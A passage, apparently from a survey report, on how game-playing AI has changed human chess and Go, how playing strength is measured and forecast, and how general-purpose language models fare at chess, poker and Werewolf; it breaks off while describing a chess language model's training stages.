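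Other researchers have tried to imitate individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), training Maia further on one person's games raises its accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from similar players whose games it has already learned from and needs only about 20 games from the new player. In Go, KataGo has a network that predicts the moves of players from a given historical period and at a given strength.

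### What a correct prediction leaves out

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching accuracy for ignoring the variety in human choices. If 60% of players choose move A in a position and 40% choose move B, a program that always plays A matches the human move 60% of the time. A program that plays A and B in the same proportions as people do matches it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, though its play is more human.

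Perplexity avoids this problem by scoring the probability a program gave to each move people played. It is the number of equally likely moves that would leave the program just as uncertain. A program that gave B no chance would get the worst possible score. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, down from a previous best of 4.67.

People's impressions are another test. Some of Allie's opponents said it felt like a human player, but they all knew it was a program. Others complained that it blundered late in games and took too long when only one move made sense. Zhang and colleagues suggest a blind test, in which players would not know whether their opponent was a person.

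Even a perfect prediction of a player's mistake would not explain why the player made it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal values. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting, so even at low ratings the network still represented the threats it failed to deal with.

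The team then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns these values into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of positions in which it chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the earlier layers already contained much of the information needed to find that move. A beginner who makes the same blunder as Maia-2 may never have noticed the threat. Because Maia-2 can predict a beginner's move even when its network contains information the beginner lacks, a coach can't infer from its mistakes what the beginner needs to learn.

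### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. If these were 49% and 52%, for example, the player's move was three percentage points worse than the program's. Shin and colleagues generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns for these comparisons. They measured novelty by looking for moves that had not appeared in earlier games.

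Professional players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played new moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues conclude that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

Other research makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that decision quality in Go was fairly stable until a strong free program became available in 2017. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. A second study found that players with access to such a program improved, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not improve significantly. This difference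 makes a general improvement in training a less likely explanation.

Players may have improved by memorising the programs' moves, especially in the opening, without understanding them better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a Go program, which is consistent with copying. Scores for move quality cannot easily separate copying from understanding, because a program also does the scoring, and anyone who repeats the moves it rates highest will score well.

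One way to check for memorisation is to examine only the moves that differ from the program's choice, as City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing Human Potential* does in its analysis of novelty. This would not rule out memorisation completely, since a player could follow a memorised line into an unfamiliar position and then choose a different move from the program's.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that the programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. This does not necessarily contradict Shin's finding of greater change, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, and new ideas may appear later in the game.

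### Elite chess players

The evidence from chess is weaker. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the choices of strong engines. Most groups improved steadily over four decades, with no jump when powerful home computers spread in the late 1990s or when neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. The exception was the youngest top players, who improved markedly in the late 1990s. In their introduction, the researchers claim marked improvements in both periods, but this does not match their summary of the results.

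Chess players may have gained less from neural networks because they already had superhuman engines, while Go professionals had no program stronger than themselves until 2016. Top chess players also had less room to improve.

Younger players may have benefited more from computers. The record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002. But internet play and large game databases arrived at about the same time as strong engines, so the falling record does not show how much engines contributed.

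### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They compared the line AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that its search had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

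v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal values along the better and worse lines, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The method keeps v as small and simple as possible and treats it as a possible concept.

The team kept a candidate concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games.

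Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

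In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later, which would otherwise have lost.

All four players improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. But the experiment had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They did not test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

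### Opening preparation and freestyle chess

Professionals now use engines to prepare their openings. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that top players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that an engine has checked and both sides know to be equal. Jacobs also reports that draws have become more common among top players, but gives no figures.

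All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana ended in draws, and faster games decided the title. A single match between two equally strong players cannot show what caused the draws, though many people blamed preparation.

Some players respond to engine preparation by choosing moves that engines rate slightly lower but opponents are unlikely to have studied. Those ratings assume the best reply, which a human opponent may not find during the game. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa won a game after playing an opening move that the grandmaster Peter Leko said he had not seen in 25 years. Carlsen has promoted freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position and makes most memorised openings useless.

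### Cheating and its detection

Tournaments forbid players to use engines during a game. One simple check for cheating counts how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice, but this mainly catches people who copy most of their moves from an engine.

Suppose a strong player normally matches the engine on 45% of moves, or 18 in a 40-move game. Copying two of the engine's moves raises the expected number to about 19, but ordinary variation is about three in either direction, so one game provides almost no evidence of copying. If the player copied two moves in each of 100 games, the expected excess would be 110 matches. Chance variation would be only about 32, so the pattern would look suspicious.

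Honest players also match engine moves when they follow memorised openings or make obvious recaptures. A better test for cheating estimates how likely a person with the player's rating would be to find each move, and programs such as Maia could help with this. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier research that identified individual players from a few games. This method might help detect when someone else is using a player's account.

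### Players' own accounts

Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". His account is compatible with the results of Bilalić and colleagues, since a player can change style without making better decisions on average. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that Go professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and use them in top-level games. Silver led the project, so he isn't an independent source, but the increased agreement between people and Go programs supports his account.

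Some players also came to doubt what people had learned about Go. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Ke Jie said after losing to AlphaGo in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Lee Sedol was more hopeful in March 2026, when he returned to the Seoul hotel where he had played AlphaGo. At an event there, a company's AI system built a Go program around an existing open-source engine in about 20 minutes, according to the Korea Herald. After a short game, Lee said the program seemed stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. But he said that human moves contain a player's personality and emotions, which AI lacks, and that "the human game can continue".

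## Measuring and forecasting playing strength

Lee Sedol judged from one short game that the new program was stronger than AlphaGo. Researchers usually rely on Elo ratings, but these need opponents that sometimes win. Once a program beats every person it plays, games against people no longer measure how strong it is.

### Where Elo ratings stop working

Testers turn a match score into a rating difference by rearranging the Elo formula:

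d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

where E is the average score per game. The result becomes unstable when one side wins nearly everything. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, AlphaGo won all but one of 495 games against other Go programs before it played Fan Hui. If those programs had all been equally strong, the formula would put AlphaGo about 1,080 points above them. One more loss would have cut the estimate to about 960, and a perfect score would have made it infinite.

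Ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared directly. Jacobs gives Stockfish a rating of around 3,653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. A gap of 800 would mean that Carlsen scores about one point in 100 games. Stockfish is clearly stronger than Carlsen, but nobody has measured that gap, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and engines earn theirs mainly against other engines. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between engines and people could show how the two scales line up, and there have been no major matches of that kind since Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006.

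Draws shrink the measured rating difference between two engines. In the Stockfish team's 2020 tests of NNUE, the new version won 2.8 games for every loss in the shorter games and 4.8 for every loss in the longer ones, but its measured rating gain was slightly smaller in the longer games because more of them were drawn. An engine that wins three games for every loss leads by 191 rating points if there are no draws, 108 if 40% of games are drawn, and 17 if 90% are.

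A program's gains against its own earlier version also tend to overstate its gains against other opponents, as Stockfish's first final against Leela after adopting NNUE suggested. Leela's own progress and the extra draws explain part of the smaller gain against Leela, but similarity between Stockfish versions probably contributes too. If the old version repeatedly misjudges one kind of position and the new version does not, the new one can exploit that mistake in game after game, while an unrelated opponent may never make it.

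Elo also uses a single number to describe each player, which can hide differences between matchups. Suppose program A wins 75% of its games against B, B wins 75% against C, and C wins 75% against A. All three get equal ratings, so the formula wrongly predicts an even score in every match. A table of head-to-head results would show the cycle, but not how a program would do against opponents that nobody has tried.

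### Measures that need fewer assumptions

Engine tournaments reduce draws by starting game pairs from openings that favour one side. From a level position, two strong engines often draw both games. If White begins with an almost decisive advantage, the better engine may win as White and draw as Black, for a score of 1½–½. If the advantage is too large, White wins both games and the score is 1–1 again. The measured gap therefore depends on the openings chosen, so these results belong on a separate scale from ordinary chess ratings.

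Tablebases let testers measure an engine's accuracy independently of any opponent. A tester can give the engine thousands of positions with seven or fewer pieces and count how often its move turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. This gives a true error rate, but only for endings. The TalkChess test of Stockfish with and without tablebases suggests that such errors have little effect on results.

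Consistency checks can find errors in a program's evaluations of positions that nobody has solved. A Go position has the same value after a rotation or reflection of the board. If a program gives Black a 70% chance of winning in one position and 55% in its mirror image, at least one estimate is wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more. A program can also give the same wrong estimate for both positions, so passing the check does not show that its estimates are accurate.

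Luck is the main difficulty in measuring playing strength in poker, but testers can subtract some of it. In the three-card game described earlier, Ann wins an average of 5/3 chips at equilibrium when she holds the ace and loses an average of one when she holds the queen. Her overall average is 1/3, so the ace is worth 4/3 more than average and the queen 4/3 less. A tester can subtract 4/3 from her result whenever she gets the ace and add 4/3 whenever she gets the queen. This reduces the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread, from 20/9 to 4/9, so the tester needs only a fifth as many hands for the same precision.

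The correction is fair even if the tester misjudges what the cards are worth, because the two cards are equally likely and their adjustments cancel on average. A bad estimate only removes less of the luck. Some luck remains after the correction, which is why the results for Pluribus still had a wide margin of error.

Exploitability, the average amount a program loses to its best possible opponent, is the strongest measure where researchers can compute it, as they did for the poker program Cepheus. Where the calculation is too large, as in chess and Go, they can instead train an opponent to beat the program. If that opponent wins, the program's exploitability is at least as large as its average loss to that opponent. If the training fails, a better opponent may still exist.

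### Handicaps in Go

Handicap games can be used to compare human and computer strength even when one side would win nearly every even game. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones, and among amateurs one stone is worth roughly one grade. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses handicap games to estimate limits on programs' strength. In 1997, three apprentice professionals from Taiwan gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. The site treats these players as 6-dan amateurs, and 11 grades below that is 6 kyu, a middling club level. A human win at this handicap would suggest that Handtalk was at most about one grade stronger than 6 kyu.

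Programs then needed steadily smaller handicaps against professionals. The results for 2008 and 2010 come from the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

| Year | Program | Human opponent | Handicap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo, on an 800-node supercomputer | 8-dan professional | 9 stones to the program | program |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone, on an 8-core personal computer | 4-dan professional | 8 stones to the program | program |
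| 2010 | MoGo and Many Faces of Go | professionals | 7 stones to the program | programs |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | none | program, 5–0 |
| 2026 | KataGo | Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world | 2 stones to the human | human, 2–1 |

By 2014, Go programs usually received a four-stone handicap against professionals. The program Fuego had beaten the world-class player Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap in 2009, but on a small board (IEEE Spectrum, 2014). Small boards allow far fewer moves, so the win was weak evidence of strength in the full game.

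### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin beat KataGo 2-1 in Seoul in July 2026, in a match marking ten years since Lee played AlphaGo (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, 2026). Estimates of the value of his two-stone handicap ranged from about 17 to 18.5 points, and the broadcast showed him with a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game.

| Date | Result | Points Shin lost from an 18.5-point start |
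|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | all of them |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

KataGo therefore gained ground in all three games, but in two of them it didn't gain enough to overtake Shin. In the first, Shin lost his lead through an error in the lower-right corner. In the second, both sides followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. Shin told Yangcheng Evening News (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026) that his plan for the opening had worked. In the third, he concentrated on territory and avoided complicated fighting. Protecting a lead suits a handicap game but would not help him from an even start.

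The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Its 20 seconds were enough for about 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin had studied the program for months. But he had never beaten an AI of similar strength in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

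Three games are too few to show that two stones make the players equal. Someone with a one-in-three chance in each game would win at least two of three about 26% of the time, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The result is evidence against a larger gap, though some analysts had suggested that top players might need six stones. Someone with a one-in-ten chance in each game would win at least two of three only about 3% of the time.

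KataGo may also play handicap games less effectively than it could. Shin remarked that it took no desperate risks when behind. In self-play, a program faces replies as good as its own, so training does little to reward traps that only a person would fall into. A strong human giving a handicap often relies on such traps.

Some headlines left out the handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says in its headline that Shin defeated the top Go AI and explains the handicap only in the article. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also omits it from the headline, and opens by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That is wrong even ignoring the handicap, because the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 by exploiting a weakness in its play, as SMARTmania reports. Shin instead won by playing good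 ordinary Go with a two-stone start. He said before the match that nobody could currently beat the program in an even game.

### Forecasts for chess

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years if the rules allowed it to compete. This is the best-known early forecast, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years after Simon's deadline, though no computer has held the official title. In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

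David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, bet against a similar forecast in August 1968. He had just beaten the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy predicted that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy staked £500, and McCarthy and his colleague Donald Michie each took half of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½ in Toronto, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. He lost the fourth game, which suggests that programs were catching up.

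In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it preferred to discuss poetry. Davis writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue thoroughly disproved this, since it could only play chess. He still credits Hofstadter with understanding why people can step back from a problem and change their approach, as Kasparov did when he found Deep Blue's weaknesses and won their first match. Deep Blue won the rematch without this ability.

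In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers it understandable that people once assumed good chess required abstract concepts, flexible plans and a model of the opponent's thinking. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast machine turned out to be enough. This outcome was hard to foresee. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a panel of experts who could not agree in 1984 whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

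### Forecasts for Go and other games

Most forecasts of when computers would beat humans at Go were too late. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times suggested that it might take a hundred years or more, according to an article quoted in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, but it took less than 20.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, was much closer. *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes a Wired article saying that he predicted in 2007 that a program would win in about ten years. His date was about right, but he expected alpha-beta search to succeed and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. The same article quotes Rémi Coulom's 2014 guess of "maybe ten years", though he added that he did not like making predictions.

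John Tromp, a strong amateur Go player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that he won the bet in 2010 by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0.

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach milestones in several games. The milestones were strictly defined, such as winning at StarCraft II from a video of the screen or learning Go from no more games than a top human has played. The table gives the median estimate of when each milestone would have an even chance of being reached.

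| Forecaster and date | Wording or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", if the rules allow it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Levy, 1968 | no program will beat him at chess within ten years | correct |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | programs that can beat anyone at chess "will be programs of general intelligence" | wrong by 1997 |
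| New York Times, 1997 | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | 18 years to beat a professional on the full board |
| Hsu, 2007 | about ten years for Go, with no significant role for Monte Carlo methods | date about right, method wrong |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Go programs will overtake the best humans in four years, if the trend continues | about one year too early |
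| Coulom, May 2014 | "maybe ten years" until a Go program wins without a handicap | 17 months |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Go programs "might beat the human world champion in about a decade" at one dan a year | two to three years |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, in about 4 years | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, but not in that tournament |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | beat the best StarCraft II players half the time from screen video, in about 6 years | AlphaStar passed 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not meet the condition |
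| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, in about 18 years | still open |

The last three results depend heavily on the conditions in the survey questions. If respondents had been asked only whether a program would reach a professional level at StarCraft, AlphaStar could count as a success. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey took place, but it had needed millions of practice games.

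### Why trends predicted chess better than Go

Chess programs improved steadily for thirty years, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Many of them played in human tournaments, so forecasters could compare programs and people on one rating scale. Engineers also kept using much the same method, alpha-beta search, which could look further ahead as hardware got faster. *ComputerChess History*, written before Deep Blue's victory, predicted that Kasparov would hold out for perhaps a few more years but called his defeat inevitable.

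Go had neither advantage. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, that the early ratings were poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments. The method also changed twice, first with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and then with neural networks. Bostrom's rate of one dan a year came from programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, before the second change.

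A sudden increase in resources made AlphaGo's strength more surprising. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, notes that the largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and found no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs in DeepMind's tests. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one.

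Brundage was right that the trend for small teams could not predict what a large company would achieve. But the following year, better methods let AlphaGo Zero overtake AlphaGo with far fewer chips, so hardware was not the lasting explanation.

Extrapolation worked for some forecasters. Yamashita's 2011 forecast missed by only one year, and Brundage notes that Michael Bowling, whose group built Cepheus, predicted that programs would master Go within five years, about a year before AlphaGo's win became public. Extrapolating from handicaps would also have given a better forecast than Bostrom's estimate of a decade. Programs needed nine stones against a professional in 2008 and four in 2014. At that pace they would have needed none by about 2019, two years after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie. This calculation is rough because the professionals and the computers differed from game to game.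 At Bostrom's own rate of improvement, programs would have closed a four-stone gap in about four years if one dan is worth one stone, so his estimate was late partly because he assumed they were much further from the top.

Simon's forecast was too early for a different reason. He had no long record of results to extend, and he admitted that very few programs of the kind he had in mind had succeeded. He expected computers to solve problems as people do, using intuition and insight as well as calculation. *ComputerChess History* attributes the missed deadline to researchers badly underestimating the complexity of human thought. That explains why Simon's approach took so long to produce a champion, but Deep Blue didn't use that approach. It needed enormous speed, and even Hsu's first chess machine, built two decades after Simon's deadline, was much too slow.

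## General-purpose language models playing chess, poker and Pokémon

Simon expected a computer chess champion to come from research on general problem-solving. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, are closer to that idea than Deep Blue was, because one model can discuss chess, write software and play many games. But they are far weaker at chess than engines are. As in Diplomacy, their results depend heavily on the harness that connects them to the game.

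### From a written position to a move

A chess harness often describes the position in a compact notation called FEN. After White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, the board part of the description reads

rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR

Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits give the number of empty squares in a run. Slashes separate the rows, which are listed from Black's side. For example, "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. The model replies with a move in text, such as "Nf6" for moving a knight to f6. The harness plays the move, waits for the opponent's reply and sends the model the new position.

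Some models play chess by continuing the record of a game as they would any other text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in 2023, has an estimated rating of about 1,700 when it plays this way, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Most newer models are reasoning models, which write out an analysis of several moves before they answer.

A chess engine generates its moves from the rules, so it cannot choose an illegal one, but a language model can. It may move a bishop through a pawn, or move a piece that the opponent captured ten moves earlier, because it has tracked the position incorrectly. Even if 99% of a model's first attempts are legal, about a third of its 40-move games will include at least one illegal attempt. Most harnesses allow a few retries, but a model that still has the position wrong may repeat the same mistake.

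### LLM Chess and ChessArena

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested language models against a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On every turn it could request the board, request a list of legal moves or make a move, but it received no record of earlier moves. A model lost the game if it gave three invalid replies in a row or used ten exchanges without moving.

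| Average result against the random player | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through invalid replies or too many exchanges | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Most of the losses came from models failing to follow the harness's instructions rather than from the opponent's play. Many models that did follow the instructions could not force checkmate within the limit of 100 moves per side.

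The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, had the highest rating, 758. The scale is matched to Chess.com, where the average player is rated 611. o3 scored 71.9% against the engine at a level rated 750 and 3% at a level rated 1,375. A player rated 758 should score about half against the 750 level, so o3 must have lost more points than expected to the weaker levels. This may be partly because timeouts counted as losses.

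Changes to the harness had large effects even against the random player. The model o4-mini scored 73.3% in the standard version, 96.7% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves so that it only had to choose a move, and 95.0% when the harness replaced its usual board diagram with FEN. Grok 3 Mini gained ten points from the first change and almost nothing from the second. With 30 games per setting, a ten-point gain could be due to chance, but o4-mini's larger gains are less likely to be.

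*ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2025) tested knowledge of the rules separately from play. The best reasoning models could name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves almost without error. Yet none of the 13 models beat Maia-1100, which imitates weak club players and is rated about 1,600 online. Nearly all played badly when they had to answer without reasoning. Some made illegal moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones, so losing track of the board was not their only problem.

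### Kaggle Game Arena

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025 as a public site where language models play each other. Fixed sets of test questions become too easy as models improve, and the answers can leak into training data. When models play each other, the opponents get stronger as models improve. Google acknowledged that engines such as Stockfish would beat every general-purpose model. OpenAI's o3 won the site's opening event, a knockout chess tournament for eight models.

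*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger competition among models available in February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. The prompt gave the position in FEN and all the moves so far, but did not list the legal moves. A model received no explanation of why a move was illegal, and it forfeited after four illegal attempts on one turn.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating, 1,325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1,297, o3 with 1,009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. These ratings can't be compared with human ones, because the scale sets the weakest model in the competition to zero. Based on their ratings, Gemini 3 Pro should score about 90 points in 100 games against GPT-5.2. According to Stockfish's evaluations of the games, the models were roughly level in the opening, possibly because they had all learned standard openings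 from their training text, and the differences between them grew in the middle game.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) says the models rely on pattern recognition and intuition, much as people do, and points to their written thoughts about pawn structure and king safety. Those thoughts show that a model can use chess vocabulary, but not that the ideas it mentions led it to the move.

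In poker, each pair of models plays 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. They play every deal twice, with the cards swapped the second time, as in the Libratus match. The hands are grouped in batches of 100, and the prompt includes the full history of the batch, showing both players' cards even after a fold. This makes it easier to work out how an opponent plays than in ordinary poker. In the three-card game described earlier, Ben never learns whether Ann was bluffing when he folds, but under these rules he could count her bluffs.

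The prompt also includes instructions to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. The score is big blinds won per 100 hands. It measures strength against the other models in the competition, not exploitability, so a model that wins there could still lose heavily to a program like Libratus.

Werewolf is a conversation game for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night, and the others try to identify them and vote them out during the day. One villager can investigate players and another can protect them. Because a good player can lose with a bad team, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,000 games to estimate each model's skill in each role. According to Kelly, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also led in Werewolf. All the players were models, so the results may not carry over to games against people. In Diplomacy,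 models have fallen for tricks that would be unlikely to fool a person.

### Why chess ratings disagree

Later models play much better than those in the 2025 tests. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates ratings from games against engines and other models. In mid-November 2026 it included several models released that month.

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal first attempts |
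|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2,178 | 1,973–2,384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1,643 | 1,545–1,741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | 1,334 | 1,079–1,589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5, very high | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% |

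Maia-1100 is rated 1,628 on this scale, so the finding that no language model could beat it is out of date. The ranges for the top models overlap too much to show which is best. GPT-5.5 ranks far below a model released in 2023, so chess strength does not rise steadily with each generation.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rated several general-purpose models while testing their own chess model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. A model's rating can vary widely between tests.

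| Test | Basis of the scale | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | engine settings matched to Chess.com | 758 | – | – | – |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | weakest model set to 0 | 1,009 | 1,325 | – | – |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | engines matched to Lichess | – | – | 2,201 | 2,071 |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | engines, Maia and a random player on a Lichess scale | 1,334 | 1,963 | 2,178 | 1,587 |

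The ratings disagree partly because a random player is rated −122 in LLM Chess and 400 on the leaderboard. The gap between o3 and a random player is 880 points in LLM Chess and 934 on the leaderboard, which is close agreement given the margins of error.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 2,200 in both tests, so different scales cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two ratings. The gap is even larger for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 1,822 in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues and 735 on the leaderboard, both on its high reasoning setting. These gaps are larger than the margins of error. The tests used different opponents, and differences in prompts or in how illegal moves were handled may also have contributed.

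The amount of reasoning is another possible cause. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores 1,963 on its high reasoning setting and 623 on medium, while Luna scores 735 on high and 1,585 on very high. A harness that cuts reasoning short could therefore lower a model's score by hundreds of points. In April, Doroshenko (2026) listed a third ranking in *AI Benchmark Digest*, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869.

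These questions are hard to settle because the games are expensive to run. A single game with GPT-5.6 Sol on its high setting often cost Bhaskar's team more than $15, so they played only 32 games per model. The margin of error is roughly 160 to 180 points because those few games were spread over eight opponents of very different strength.

### Queen: a language model with a chess network inside

Queen, a chess model built by Bhaskar and colleagues, helps separate skill with language from skill at chess. It connects SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no special training in chess, to a network from the Leela Chess Zero project. Leela's network turns the position into lists of numbers, one for each square, and new connecting layers let the language model use these numbers while it writes. Training had three stages.

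1. The connecting layers learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a row or which captures are legal. Later questions asked about the position after up to eight further moves. By the end, the model answered at least 96% of each type correctly.
2. The model learned to explain positions from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After this stage it had a rating of 1,782.
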